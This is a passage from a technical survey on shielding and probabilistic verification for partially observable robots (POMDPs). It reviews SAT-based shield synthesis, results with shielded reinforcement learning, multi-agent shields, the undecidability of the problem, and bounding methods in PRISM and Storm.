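- From state s, the policy has a path to the goal of at most j steps.

The formula requires at least one action for every observation. If a state is reachable, every state that the chosen actions could lead to must be reachable too. No reachable state may be bad, and each must have a path to the goal. The variables refer to single states and observations, so their number grows at most quadratically with the number of states. A solution still covers whole supports, because the states that share an observation and from which the policy wins form a winning support, and every subset of that support is also winning.

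In the maze, a memoryless policy can win from the corridor. It heads inwards from cells 1 and 5 and south from cells 3 and 7. In cells 2 and 4, which look the same, it chooses east or west at random until it reaches cell 3. But it cannot also win from cells 6 and 8, because they look like cell 7 but require a move north.

To get past this limit, Junges and colleagues add *shortcuts*. A shortcut is an extra action that means "from here on, follow the policy already found". In the model it leads straight to the goal from states where that policy wins and to a bad state from everywhere else. The solver can then find another simple policy, which goes north from cells 6, 7 and 8 and then takes the shortcut. This adds {6, 7, 8} to the winning region. The algorithm repeats the search, adding a shortcut for each new policy, until the solver finds no new policy. The final version writes the shortcuts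 into the formula instead of enlarging the POMDP.

The algorithm is sound, because every support it adds comes with a policy that satisfies the formula. It is not complete by itself, because some supports may need a policy with more memory than simple policies joined by shortcuts can provide, and the search can stop before it finds them. Giving the policies more memory would eventually make the search complete, but would also make the formula larger. A shield that uses an incomplete region still keeps the robot safe. The robot can always stay inside the region and still has a path to the goal, though the shield may block some safe actions.

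Junges and colleagues compared this algorithm with a probabilistic model checker applied to the belief-support MDP. They limited each run to one processor core, 6 GB of memory and 15 minutes.

| Problem | States | Belief supports | SAT-based algorithm | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, grid size 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Maze with traps, grid size 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s | Out of memory |
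| Rover that must refuel, grid size 6 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Rock collection, grid size 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | 400 s |
| Rock collection, grid size 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | Out of time |
| Avoiding patrols, grid size 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | Out of time |

Junges and colleagues report that the SAT-based regions matched the largest possible ones on their benchmarks. However, the model checker finished only three of the twelve problems in the full comparison, and it could not confirm the match for the hardest cases because it ran out of time or memory.

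Stopping as soon as the algorithm finds a policy for the robot's starting position is quicker but produces a more conservative shield. For the maze of grid size 8, stopping early took less than a second and gave a region of about 4.5 × 10⁹ supports, while running to the end took 30 seconds and gave about 3.8 × 10¹⁴.

### How wrong can the model be?

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, worked out which modelling errors these shields tolerate. Let P be the transition probabilities of the real system and P′ those of the model. An avoid shield computed from the model is valid for the real system if the model over-approximates it:

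P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⇒ P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

The model must contain every transition that the real system has. It may also contain others, which can only make the supports larger and the shield more conservative. One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, requiring every transition in the model to exist in the real system, which would not be enough. For example, if a corridor robot's moves sometimes fail but the model assumes they never do, the model meets the reversed condition because successful moves do happen, yet the estimator soon loses track of where the robot is.

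A reach-avoid shield needs a model with exactly the transitions that are possible in the real environment. Suppose the model includes a door that sometimes opens, and this door is the only way out of a passage once the robot has entered. If the real door is permanently locked, the shield still lets the robot enter the passage, where it stays safe but never reaches its goal.

| Condition | Avoid shield | Reach-avoid shield |
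|---|---|---|
| Positive probabilities have the wrong values | Still valid | Still valid |
| The model has extra transitions | Still valid, perhaps more conservative | The robot may never reach the goal |
| The model lacks a real transition | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Which policies the guarantee covers | All that obey the shield | Those that obey it and are fair |

These theorems allow errors in the transitions and rewards, but not in the sensor model. If a sensor produces a reading that has zero probability in the robot's true state under the model, the update removes that state from the support. The shield may then allow actions that are safe in the remaining states but unsafe in the true one.

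The definition of an avoid shield also permits a shield that allows no actions. Such a shield is stuck from the first step, and the guarantee holds trivially because no policy can act. Useful shields are computed from a region in which every support has a way to stay inside. Even these shields can get stuck if the robot starts outside the region or the model is wrong.

### Training with and without a shield

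Carr and colleagues tested reach-avoid shields on six grid problems with five learning methods then in common use: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. The robots had to collect rocks, refuel on the way to a goal, cross a maze of traps, keep away from patrols, escape a faster robot or intercept one. Computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

The detailed safety figures below are for REINFORCE, which updates a neural network after each complete episode. They are averages over the six problems for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

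| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the robot violated its specification in 63% of training episodes. With the shield, it had no violations, which was expected because the simulator and the shield used the same model. This result confirms that the software worked, but it does not test whether a model of a real place would be accurate.

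The last two rows concern robots that trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then lost it. Robots that lost the shield all at once had never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions, and they committed violations in nearly half of the remaining episodes. In the gradual version, the probability of applying the shield fell from one to zero, so the robots received a few penalties while the shield still prevented most accidents. These robots were far safer, but no theorem guarantees safety once the shield is off. Carr and colleagues suggest this approach for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical.

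Some learners also received the current belief support as an extra input, without a shield. This often helped them learn faster but did not make them safe. In one run in the maze of traps, a DQN learner estimated the highest reward for moving south, because south was a good move from most of its possible positions. It went south twice and hit a trap. The shield would have blocked any move that could lead to a trap from even one possible position.

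Shielded robots often learned faster because their episodes did not end in early crashes. In the same maze, an unshielded robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded robot moving at random reached the exit after about 47. In the escape problem the gain was small, because the moves the shield blocked would seldom have caused a collision. A shielded robot moving at random reached the goal in only 8% of episodes there, compared with about 1% without a shield. A fair policy is guaranteed to reach the goal eventually, but not within any set time.

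A shield can even reduce the reward. The refuelling rover has to set out for its goal without being certain that its fuel will last. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover often took that risk and arrived within 13 steps. The shield made the rover turn back to recharge whenever its fuel might run out, so the episode ended before it could arrive. This disadvantage faded as the episodes grew longer.

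### Shields built from parts

Even the SAT-based algorithm runs out of time on larger grids. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* divides the POMDP into overlapping parts and computes a shield for each. In the maze of traps, the parts are the four quadrants of the grid. The escape and interception problems have 16 parts, one for each combination of the two robots' quadrants.

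Each part contains its own states and every state reachable from them in one action. States beyond the border are endpoints, where the model stops, and they are bad in the part if they are bad in the whole model. For a reach-avoid specification, a part without the real goal uses exits towards the goal as its own goals. While the robot runs, each shield receives the portion of the belief support that lies in its part, and the robot may take only actions that all the shields allow.

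A theorem in the paper states that this combination never lets the robot enter a bad state, as long as the parts together cover every state and include every possible starting state. This is because every state that an action can lead to belongs to some part, and that part's shield blocks the action if the state is bad.

The theorem does not guarantee that the combined shields always leave the robot an allowed action. Suppose the two look-alike aisles with pits on opposite sides belong to different parts of the model, and the robot might be in either. One shield allows only a right turn and the other only a left turn, so together they block both. A shield for the whole model would have kept the robot out of that situation, but each separate shield covers only one of the two aisles.

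| Problem | States in the whole model | One shield | Shields in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, grid size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps, grid size 20 | 401 | Out of time | 1,605 s |
| Refuelling, grid size 16 | 4,609 | Out of time | 860 s |
| Interception, grid size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Interception, grid size 16 | 49,235 | Out of time | 4,601 s |

The time limit was 100,000 seconds. According to the abstract, the method provides safety in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other methods can handle, but the reported sizes support a smaller claim. Within each problem, the largest model solved in parts had about 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest solved with one shield. This range excludes one escape problem whose size the paper does not give.

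Neither type of shield allowed any violations. During training, 75% of runs succeeded with the combined shields, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with no shield. After training, 95% of runs succeeded with either type of shield. People chose all the divisions to suit the symmetry of each problem, and a poor division would make the shields more conservative.

### Several robots with separate views

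With several robots, whether an action is safe can depend on what another robot does at the same moment. Suppose two robots face each other across a doorway that has room for one. Either can enter safely if the other waits, but they can collide if each robot's own shield lets it choose between entering and waiting. The shields must therefore allow only actions that are safe in every combination. For example, one robot may enter or wait while the other may only wait.

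In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis divided a central shield into individual shields of this kind, which need no communication while the robots run. They assumed that every robot sees the whole state. Their 2024 paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, drops that assumption.

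Each robot's allowed actions may then depend only on its own observations. Tripakis and Amato (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, summarise the condition: in every state, every combination of actions that the robots' separate observations allow must be safe. A SAT solver can search for suitable sets. For two robots, let x(i, o, a) mean that robot i may take action a after observation o. If actions a₁ and a₂ are unsafe together in a state where the robots observe o₁ and o₂, the formula must include:

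not x(1, o₁, a₁) or not x(2, o₂, a₂)

The formula must also leave each robot at least one action for each observation. For example, if neither robot in the doorway can see the other, the solver has to set the right of way in advance.

Letting the sets depend on a few past observations makes the shields more permissive. In one test environment, robots usually see one cell around them but can occasionally extend their view to five cells. A robot that remembers a recent long view can move freely, because no other robot can have come close since. As the memory goes out of date, the shield becomes conservative again. Longer histories make the formula larger and the search slower. It is undecidable in general whether local observations are enough to guarantee safety, so a failed search with a short history does not prove that no suitable shields exist.

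All these methods need a model and a safety specification. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train shields without either, but again only for robots that see the full state.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) let a designer describe safe joint behaviour in a small formal language. A program turns the description into one shield per robot, and each shield tracks which joint situations fit its robot's observations. In one example, two robots that see nothing still reach their targets without colliding because both shields follow the same three-step schedule.

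Yang and Yoshida measured how often such shields get stuck when robots on small grids with many obstacles choose at random among the actions their shields allow. This table shows results for the more permissive of two shield designs on a four-by-four grid.

| Robots | Range of view | Collision without shields | Collision with shields | Stuck | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 72.7% | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
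| 2 | 1 cell | 72.7% | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | None | 72.7% | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 96.9% | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 96.9% | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The more conservative design never ran out of safe actions, but it often made the robots stay where they were, and all of them reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs on this grid. The permissive design did much better when the robots could see far enough, but with three robots that saw only one cell around them, it ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. When that happens, the robot has not collided with anything, but the shield cannot guarantee that any of its next actions is safe, including standing still.

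## What can probabilistic verification prove about a partially observable robot?

A shield that accepts no risk can leave a robot with few actions or none. Probabilistic verification computes the risk, so a designer can decide whether to accept it. When some of the state is hidden, a program can quickly compute how often a given policy fails, but no program can determine how well the best policy would do for every POMDP.

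### Checking one policy

A designer can write a policy with finite memory as a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of memory nodes. In each node, the observation determines the robot's action and the next node. For the robot that senses only the colour of its cell, the policy with a 0.729 chance of staying safe needs four nodes to count the robot's three moves to the right.

Under a fixed controller, the robot's state s and the controller's node n change at random from step to step, so the pair forms a Markov chain, which is an MDP with one action per state. Let f(s, n) be the probability of eventually reaching a bad state from that pair. A model checker solves the equations

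f(s, n) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s′, n′)

where a and n′ are the action and the next node that the controller picks in node n after the observation for s. The value of f is 1 in bad states and 0 wherever the robot can no longer reach one. The colour-sensing robot has 12 cells and four nodes, so there are at most 48 unknowns.

The equations refer to the true state, which the controller never observes. The model checker can use the true state because it analyses the model at design time, and only the controller has to rely on observations. The result holds for that policy whether the designer wrote it by hand or found it by search or machine learning.

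### An MDP whose states are beliefs

To find the best policy, one can turn the POMDP into a *belief MDP*, whose states are the POMDP's beliefs. When the robot takes action a in belief b, it receives observation o with probability Pr(o | a, b), and each possible observation leads to one updated belief. The robot can always compute its belief, so nothing in the belief MDP is hidden, and the best policy for the belief MDP is also the best policy for the POMDP.

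Verification is difficult because even a tiny POMDP can have infinitely many beliefs. Suppose a robot has to cross a loading bay under a crane it cannot see. While the crane is over the bay, it leaves for good with probability 1/2 at each step. The robot can wait or cross, and it collides if it crosses before the crane leaves. The probability that the crane is still there is 1/2 after one wait, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three, so the belief never repeats as the robot keeps waiting.

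If the robot crosses after n waits, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. One more wait always improves its chances, so there is no best policy. The success probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it, so the guarantee is limit-sure but not almost-sure. This scenario adapts a three-state example from *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022).

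Some POMDPs have a finite belief MDP. This is always the case if the robot can never return to an earlier state, although the number of beliefs may still be exponential in the size of the model.

### What exactly is undecidable

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every POMDP and every number p, whether some policy has a probability greater than p of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) and notes that it holds even for a robot that receives no information, whose policy is just a fixed list of actions. Approximating the best probability is also impossible in general.

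For any number of steps n, a program can compute the best probability of success within n steps, because there are only finitely many histories of that length. These values rise towards the true optimum as n grows. The program will therefore eventually find a good enough policy if one exists, but it may run for ever if none does, because it cannot rule out that a longer plan would do better.

Avoid specifications are easier to handle. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if any policy keeps the robot safe for ever with probability above a threshold, some finite-state controller does too. The longer a run stays safe, the more the belief concentrates on states from which the robot can surely remain safe. A controller can therefore follow the original policy for long enough, ignore the unlikely states that remain, and switch to a policy based on the belief's support. A program can bound the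 best probability of staying safe for ever from below by checking every finite-state controller in turn, and from above by computing the best probability of staying safe for n steps as n grows. These bounds converge, so the program can compute the probability to any precision. It still cannot always decide whether the probability exceeds a threshold, because when the two are equal, the bounds can keep narrowing without ever ruling out either answer.

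A fixed time limit makes the exact question decidable for both kinds of specification. With a limit of H steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. A program can therefore solve it with polynomial memory, but probably not in polynomial time. A robot with 4 actions and 5 observations already has about 10¹³ possible ten-step histories. Almost-sure questions about reaching a goal are decidable even without a time limit, because they depend only on belief supports.

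Discounting also handles the infinite horizon, but if an event at step t is weighted by 0.95ᵗ, a certain crash at step 100 counts as a risk of only 0.006. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) rejects discounting for this reason and computes bounds on the undiscounted probability instead.

### Which bound supports which claim

The true value is never below a sound lower bound or above a sound upper bound. Which bound a designer needs depends on the claim they want to prove.

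| Claim | What proves it |
|---|---|
| Some policy reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.9 | A lower bound of 0.9 on the best chance of success |
| No policy reaches the goal safely with probability above 0.95 | An upper bound of 0.95 on the best chance of success |
| No policy reaches a bad state with probability above 0.1 | An upper bound of 0.1 on the highest chance of reaching a bad state |
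| Some policy reaches a bad state with probability at least 0.2 | A lower bound of 0.2 on the highest chance of reaching a bad state |

When the designer can choose the robot's controller, the lower bound in the first row is the safety claim, because it usually comes with a policy that achieves it and that the designer can install. The upper bound in the second row shows how much room there is for improvement, or can show that the requirement is impossible to meet with these sensors.

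The third row matters when the policy belongs to an adversary, such as an intruder whom a patrol robot should keep out, or to a controller that nobody has verified. Assuming that such a policy sees the full state is safe but often far too pessimistic. In a nine-state example by Bork and colleagues, a policy that sees the state can reach a bad state with probability 1. For policies that rely on observations, the highest probability is between 0.65 and 0.7, or 0.58 if the policy has no memory. Assuming that an adversary has no memory is therefore risky, because it can underestimate the probability of reaching a bad state.

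### Covering the beliefs with a grid

Norman, Parker and Zou published a method in 2017 that replaces the infinitely many beliefs with a finite grid. A grid with a resolution of 4, for instance, contains only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/4. When an action leads to a belief b between grid points, the method replaces b with a random choice among neighbouring grid points whose probability-weighted average is b. The method is part of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker.

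Suppose the robot is in state 1 with probability 2/3 and in state 2 with probability 1/3. Two neighbouring grid points are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give the right average:

1/3 · (1, 0) + 2/3 · (1/2, 1/2) = (2/3, 1/3)

Let V(b) be the highest probability of success from belief b. If b is the average of grid points bᵢ with weights wᵢ, then:

V(b) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · V(bᵢ)

The inequality holds because the robot in the finite model learns which grid point the lottery picked, and a robot with extra information can do at least as well as before. Solving the finite model therefore gives an upper bound on the highest probability. A safety claim needs this bound when the target is a bad state, but when the target is a goal, the bound is optimistic and does not prove that the robot can achieve that probability. PRISM also derives a policy from the grid and evaluates it to obtain a lower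 bound. If the two bounds are too far apart, the user can refine the grid and repeat the analysis, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain.

Refining the grid takes a lot of time and memory. If 16 states share an observation, a grid of resolution 4 has 3,876 points for that observation, and a grid of resolution 12 has more than 17 million. In one test with only 17 states and 4 observations, PRISM took two seconds to return a correct but almost useless interval, from 0.21 to 1.0. At resolution 12 it ran out of memory. Bork and colleagues built a version for the model checker Storm that creates grid points only when it reaches them. This version lowered the upper bound to 0.94. Exploring beliefs without a grid gave a lower bound of 0.93.

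### Exploring up to a cut-off

A program can also explore the true belief MDP step by step and stop at some frontier. It then needs a lower or upper bound on the value of each belief b on the frontier, which gives the same kind of bound on the value of the initial belief.

For an upper bound, the program assumes that the robot will see the state from then on. Let M(s) be the highest probability of success from state s with full observation, which ordinary MDP methods can compute. For a lower bound, it assumes that the robot will follow some simple fixed policy from then on, and U(s) is the success probability of that policy from s:

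Σₛ b(s) · U(s) ≤ V(b) ≤ Σₛ b(s) · M(s)

Suppose the analysis of the loading-bay robot stops after two waits, when the crane is still there with probability 1/4. A robot that could see the crane would always cross safely, so the upper bound on the probability of a safe crossing is 1. The fixed policy "cross now" succeeds if the crane has gone, so the lower bound is 3/4. Stopping after five waits raises the lower bound to 0.969.

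Storm uses both kinds of cut-off, and combines them with the grid for upper bounds. Bork and colleagues tested its lower bounds on these problems, among others:

| Problem | States | Observations | PRISM | Storm, lower bound | Storm, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, size 4 | 1,226 | 384 | Out of time or memory | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Drone, size 4, more observations | 1,226 | 761 | Out of time or memory | 0.86 | 0.97 |
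| Refuelling, size 6 | 208 | 50 | 0.67 to 0.72 in 4,625 s | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Refuelling, size 8 | 470 | 66 | Out of time or memory | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Storm computed each lower bound in less than a second. For the drone with fewer observations, some policy provably meets a requirement of 0.75, and no policy can meet a requirement of 0.95. Whether any policy can meet a requirement of 0.9 remains open.

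Assuming full observation at the frontier can be very optimistic. In the smaller refuelling problem, a robot that sees its state succeeds with probability 0.98, whereas the optimum under partial observation is 0.67. Stopping early would leave much of that difference in the upper bound. Cut-offs also work badly when the belief slowly approaches a limit, as it does under the crane. For such cases Bork and colleagues add *belief clipping*, which moves a belief to a nearby one and assigns the worst possible value to the probability it removes. This keeps the lower bound sound but takes more time. On a network model with about 200,000 states, cut-offs alone took 290 seconds, and adding clipping took 6,640 seconds without improving the bound.

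If the belief MDP is finite, exploring all of it can be much better than approximating it. On Crypt, a benchmark with about 70,000 states, Storm explored every reachable belief and found the exact value of 0.2 in under nine seconds. With a time limit of half an hour, the refined grid still gave an upper bound of 0.94.

Other programs use *heuristic search*, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for each belief it visits and expands the beliefs that seem most useful for narrowing the gap between the bounds. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) adapts this technique to reaching a goal without discounting. Its lower bounds start from policies that ignore all observations, its upper bounds start from the assumption that the state is fully observable, and the paper proves that every update keeps both sound.

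*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example with a larger model, a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The players know which kinds of fruit are left on the trees but not how many pieces. The POMDP has 22,469 states and 546 observations. Storm's lower and upper bounds agree to at least five decimal places, at 0.63135. This is also the value with full observation, because a policy can count the fruit as the players pick it.

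In a variant, somebody steals a random amount of fruit before the game starts, so the players can no longer work out what is left by counting. The best probability is 0.65986, compared with 0.66574 for players who can see everything. The bounds again agree to the digits shown, but the computation takes much longer than with full observation. Because no method works for every POMDP, Storm has no standard model-checking command for them, so the user has to choose an approximation and its settings.

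### Searching for a small controller

A designer can avoid beliefs by searching for a good finite-state controller and checking it as a Markov chain. The value of any controller is a lower bound on what the best policy can achieve, and the controller itself is a policy ready to install. A failed search proves much less, because even if a program rules out every controller with two nodes, one with three nodes might work.

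The number of candidates grows very fast. With 4 actions and 10 observations, there are about a million deterministic controllers with one node and 10¹⁸ with two. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, organise the search in two stages. An outer stage decides which set of controllers to consider, for example by adding memory, and an inner stage searches that set. The tool PAYNT implements searches of this kind in two main ways:

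- *Abstraction refinement* analyses many controllers at once. It builds an MDP that may switch freely between them, and if even the best policy for that MDP fails, it discards the whole set. Otherwise it splits the set and tries again.
- *Counterexample-guided search* checks one controller at a time. If the controller fails, the program looks for a few of its choices that are enough to cause the failure and discards every controller that shares them.

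For controllers that choose at random, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, treat each unknown probability in the controller as a variable. The product of POMDP and controller is then a Markov chain with variables in its transition probabilities, and finding a good controller means finding good values for them. This is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Limiting the controller's memory therefore makes the problem decidable, but it remains hard.

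*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) alternates between belief exploration and controller search, using each to improve the other. A controller from the search gives better values at the cut-offs, and the explored part of the belief MDP yields a controller that guides the next search. The combination found better controllers than either method alone, using less time and memory.

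Chakraborty and colleagues instead let a fast planner without guarantees propose the actions. Their method works as follows:

1. The planner suggests an action after each of a few short histories.
2. A learning algorithm generalises these suggestions to a finite-state controller.
3. Storm checks the controller. If it meets the threshold, the method stops.
4. If not, Storm returns a set of failing runs. The algorithm finds a point where the controller departs from the planner's advice, and uses it to improve the controller.

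For the colour-sensing robot and a threshold of 0.7, the first controller keeps moving right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, more than the 0.3 that the threshold allows. The algorithm uses this failing run to add memory, and the next controller, the one with four nodes, meets the threshold.

The safety guarantee comes entirely from the final check, so it holds even though the planner in these experiments optimises a discounted reward, which would be a weak basis for a safety claim. Poor output from the planner can only prevent the method from finding a controller. The method is certain to finish if the planner's own policy meets the threshold with a small margin and needs only finite memory.

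No search method is best on every problem. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) combines a logical solver with a probabilistic model checker. On one set of benchmarks, this method solved as many problems as an extended version of PAYNT, and each solved 16 that the other did not. The tests included models with more than a million states. The number of possible controllers and the memory they need can matter more than the number of states.

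### Replacing uncertainty with an opponent

A lower bound can also come from a game in which nothing is hidden. Winterer, Junges and colleagues, in *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction*, construct it for a robot that knows its own position but sees moving obstacles only when they are near. All states with the same observation become one position of the game. A round has three moves:

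1. The robot picks an action at its current position.
2. An opponent picks one of the states that the position contains.
3. Chance picks the next state according to the POMDP's probabilities for that state and action, and the game moves to the position that contains it.

Both players can see the position, so a model checker for stochastic games can solve the game efficiently. The game has only one robot position per observation, whereas the safety games on belief supports could have exponentially many.

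If a policy succeeds with probability at least p against every opponent in the game, it also succeeds with probability at least p in the POMDP. The hidden state in the POMDP follows some probability distribution, so the result is an average over the states with the same observation. The opponent can always choose the worst of these states, and an average is never worse than the worst case. The policy often does better than p in the POMDP.

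The method is incomplete because the opponent is too strong. If the robot is equally likely to be in either of the look-alike aisles with pits on opposite sides, any turn succeeds with probability 1/2. In the game, however, the opponent picks the aisle after the robot chooses its turn, so it can always make that turn fatal, and the game's value is 0. The opponent's choices also need not be consistent from one step to the next, so an obstacle that disappears behind a wall may reappear at the other end of the room one step later.

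Winterer and colleagues tested the method on a robot that shares a room with a randomly moving vacuum cleaner. The robot sees up to three cells away and has to cross the room without a collision.

| Room | States in the POMDP | PRISM on the POMDP | States in the game | Lower bound from the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 983 | 0.9556 in 1.8 s | 1,348 | 0.9556 in 0.08 s |
| 5 × 5 | 2,835 | 0.9882 in 176 s | 6,124 | 0.9740 in 0.6 s |
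| 5 × 6 | 4,390 | 0.9945 in 4,215 s | 8,058 | 0.9785 in 0.5 s |
| 6 × 6 | 6,705 | Out of memory | 10,592 | 0.9830 in 1.9 s |
| 20 × 20 | Too large to build | – | 199,144 | 0.9921 in 123 s |
| 50 × 50 | Too large to build | – | 1,395,184 | 0.9921 in 3,130 s |

The times exclude model building. In the 20 × 20-cell room, a robot that sees everything succeeds with probability 0.9999, so the bound of 0.9921 is at most 0.0078 below the true optimum.

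The bound is much weaker where the vacuum cleaner can stay out of sight for long. In a corridor four cells wide, it fell from 0.92 at a length of 40 to 0.83 at a length of 100, because the opponent could make the robot meet the same vacuum cleaner again and again. To prevent this, Winterer and colleagues add some history to each game state, such as the regions where the vacuum cleaner could be. The opponent must then place the vacuum cleaner somewhere consistent with that history. With this change, the bound was 0.98 at every length tested. The game had only about 8% more states, though solving it took up to four times as long.

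Better sensors can also raise the bound. In a test with two rooms joined by a doorway that the robot could not see through, the bound was 0.51, and two cameras near the doorway raised it to 0.998. A low bound does not prove that the robot is unsafe, but the places where collisions happen in the game suggest where a camera would be useful. Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017) point out in *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* that refinement cannot make the method complete, because a complete method would solve an undecidable problem.

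### Robots that sometimes learn their state

Undecidability comes from uncertainty that can build up without limit. Belly and colleagues study POMDPs in which this cannot happen. A POMDP is *weakly revealing* if, whatever the policy, the robot almost surely learns its exact state infinitely often. It is *strongly revealing* if the robot has some chance of learning its exact state at every step, for example from a signal that may arrive at any moment and identify the current state. Each revelation removes the accumulated uncertainty by reducing the belief to a single state.

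For strongly revealing POMDPs, an algorithm that uses only belief supports can decide almost-sure questions that are undecidable for POMDPs in general, such as whether the robot can visit bad states only finitely often. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) extends this result by showing that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of success in exponential time and can also decide limit-sure questions.

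The condition is strict because the signal has to reveal the full state. An exact position fix gives a delivery robot's location but doesn't reveal whether a pedestrian is standing behind a van. There must also be some chance of a signal in every state, so a tunnel without reception can violate the condition. Weak revelations may be extremely rare. Belly and colleagues describe a family of models in which 22 states are enough to delay the first revelation until at least step 1,048,575. They also show that revelations do not make games with an opponent decidable.

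Revelations do not make short missions easier to plan either. Bovy and colleagues prove that planning for a fixed number of steps remains PSPACE-hard for revealing POMDPs, even if each state is revealed half the time. The policy must still work well when no revelation comes during the mission, which is always possible. The problem drops to NP-complete if the robot sees either its exact state or nothing at all, because the policy needs to track only the last state seen, when the robot saw it and the current time.

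*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) limits uncertainty in another way, by requiring that the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Each state in the belief support then has at most one successor for a given action and observation, so the support can shrink but never grow. One example is a robot whose moves never fail but which does not know which of several maps is correct. For such models, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal to any precision. If a wheel may slip without the robot noticing, one state can have two successors with the same observation, and the model no longer belongs to this class.

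## Can a shield keep the probability of failure below a limit?

If every movement beside a stairwell has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a fall, a shield that allows no risk prevents the robot from moving there at all. A designer might prefer a shield that keeps the probability of failure below a limit, such as 1%, whatever controller the robot uses. Such a shield is hard to build even for a robot that can observe its full state.

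### Blocking actions that add too much risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, measure the risk of each action with a model checker. Let r(s, a) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve after action a in state s, and let r(s) be the smallest of these values over all actions. Their shield uses the rule:

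allowed(s) = { a : δ · r(s, a) ≤ r(s) }

The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0 every action passes, with δ = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the lowest possible risk, and with δ = 1 only the safest actions pass. The safest action always passes, so the shield always leaves at least one action available. But if the safest action carries no risk, r(s) is 0, and for any positive δ the shield again blocks every action with some risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a version that avoids this by comparing r(s, a) with a fixed limit.

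Over an unlimited run, even a tiny risk at every step makes failure almost certain. Designers therefore often count only failures within the next h steps, where h might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery. The lowest risk within h steps follows from the lowest risk within h − 1 steps:

rₕ(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · rₕ₋₁(s′)

The value is always 1 in bad states, and r₀ is 0 in all others. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and h.

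Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from games in small mazes and computed risks over the next ten steps. For a classic maze, the part of the model that matters for safety had about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the whole game, and they analysed it in pieces of about a million states. During training, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% with one ghost and from 4% to 40% with two. With four ghosts, the player never won even with the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

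### Small risks add up

A shield that tests each action separately can let the risk of the whole run exceed the limit. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this limit if it takes action B at most once. Suppose B fails with probability 0.1 and the alternative, A, never fails. The shield tests each action as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. One B followed only by As has a risk of 0.1, so B passes the test at every step. The shield therefore allows the robot to pick B four times, which gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344.

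Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can defeat their shield. They considered a stricter test that assumes the worst possible choices after each action, but this test can leave the robot with no allowed action.

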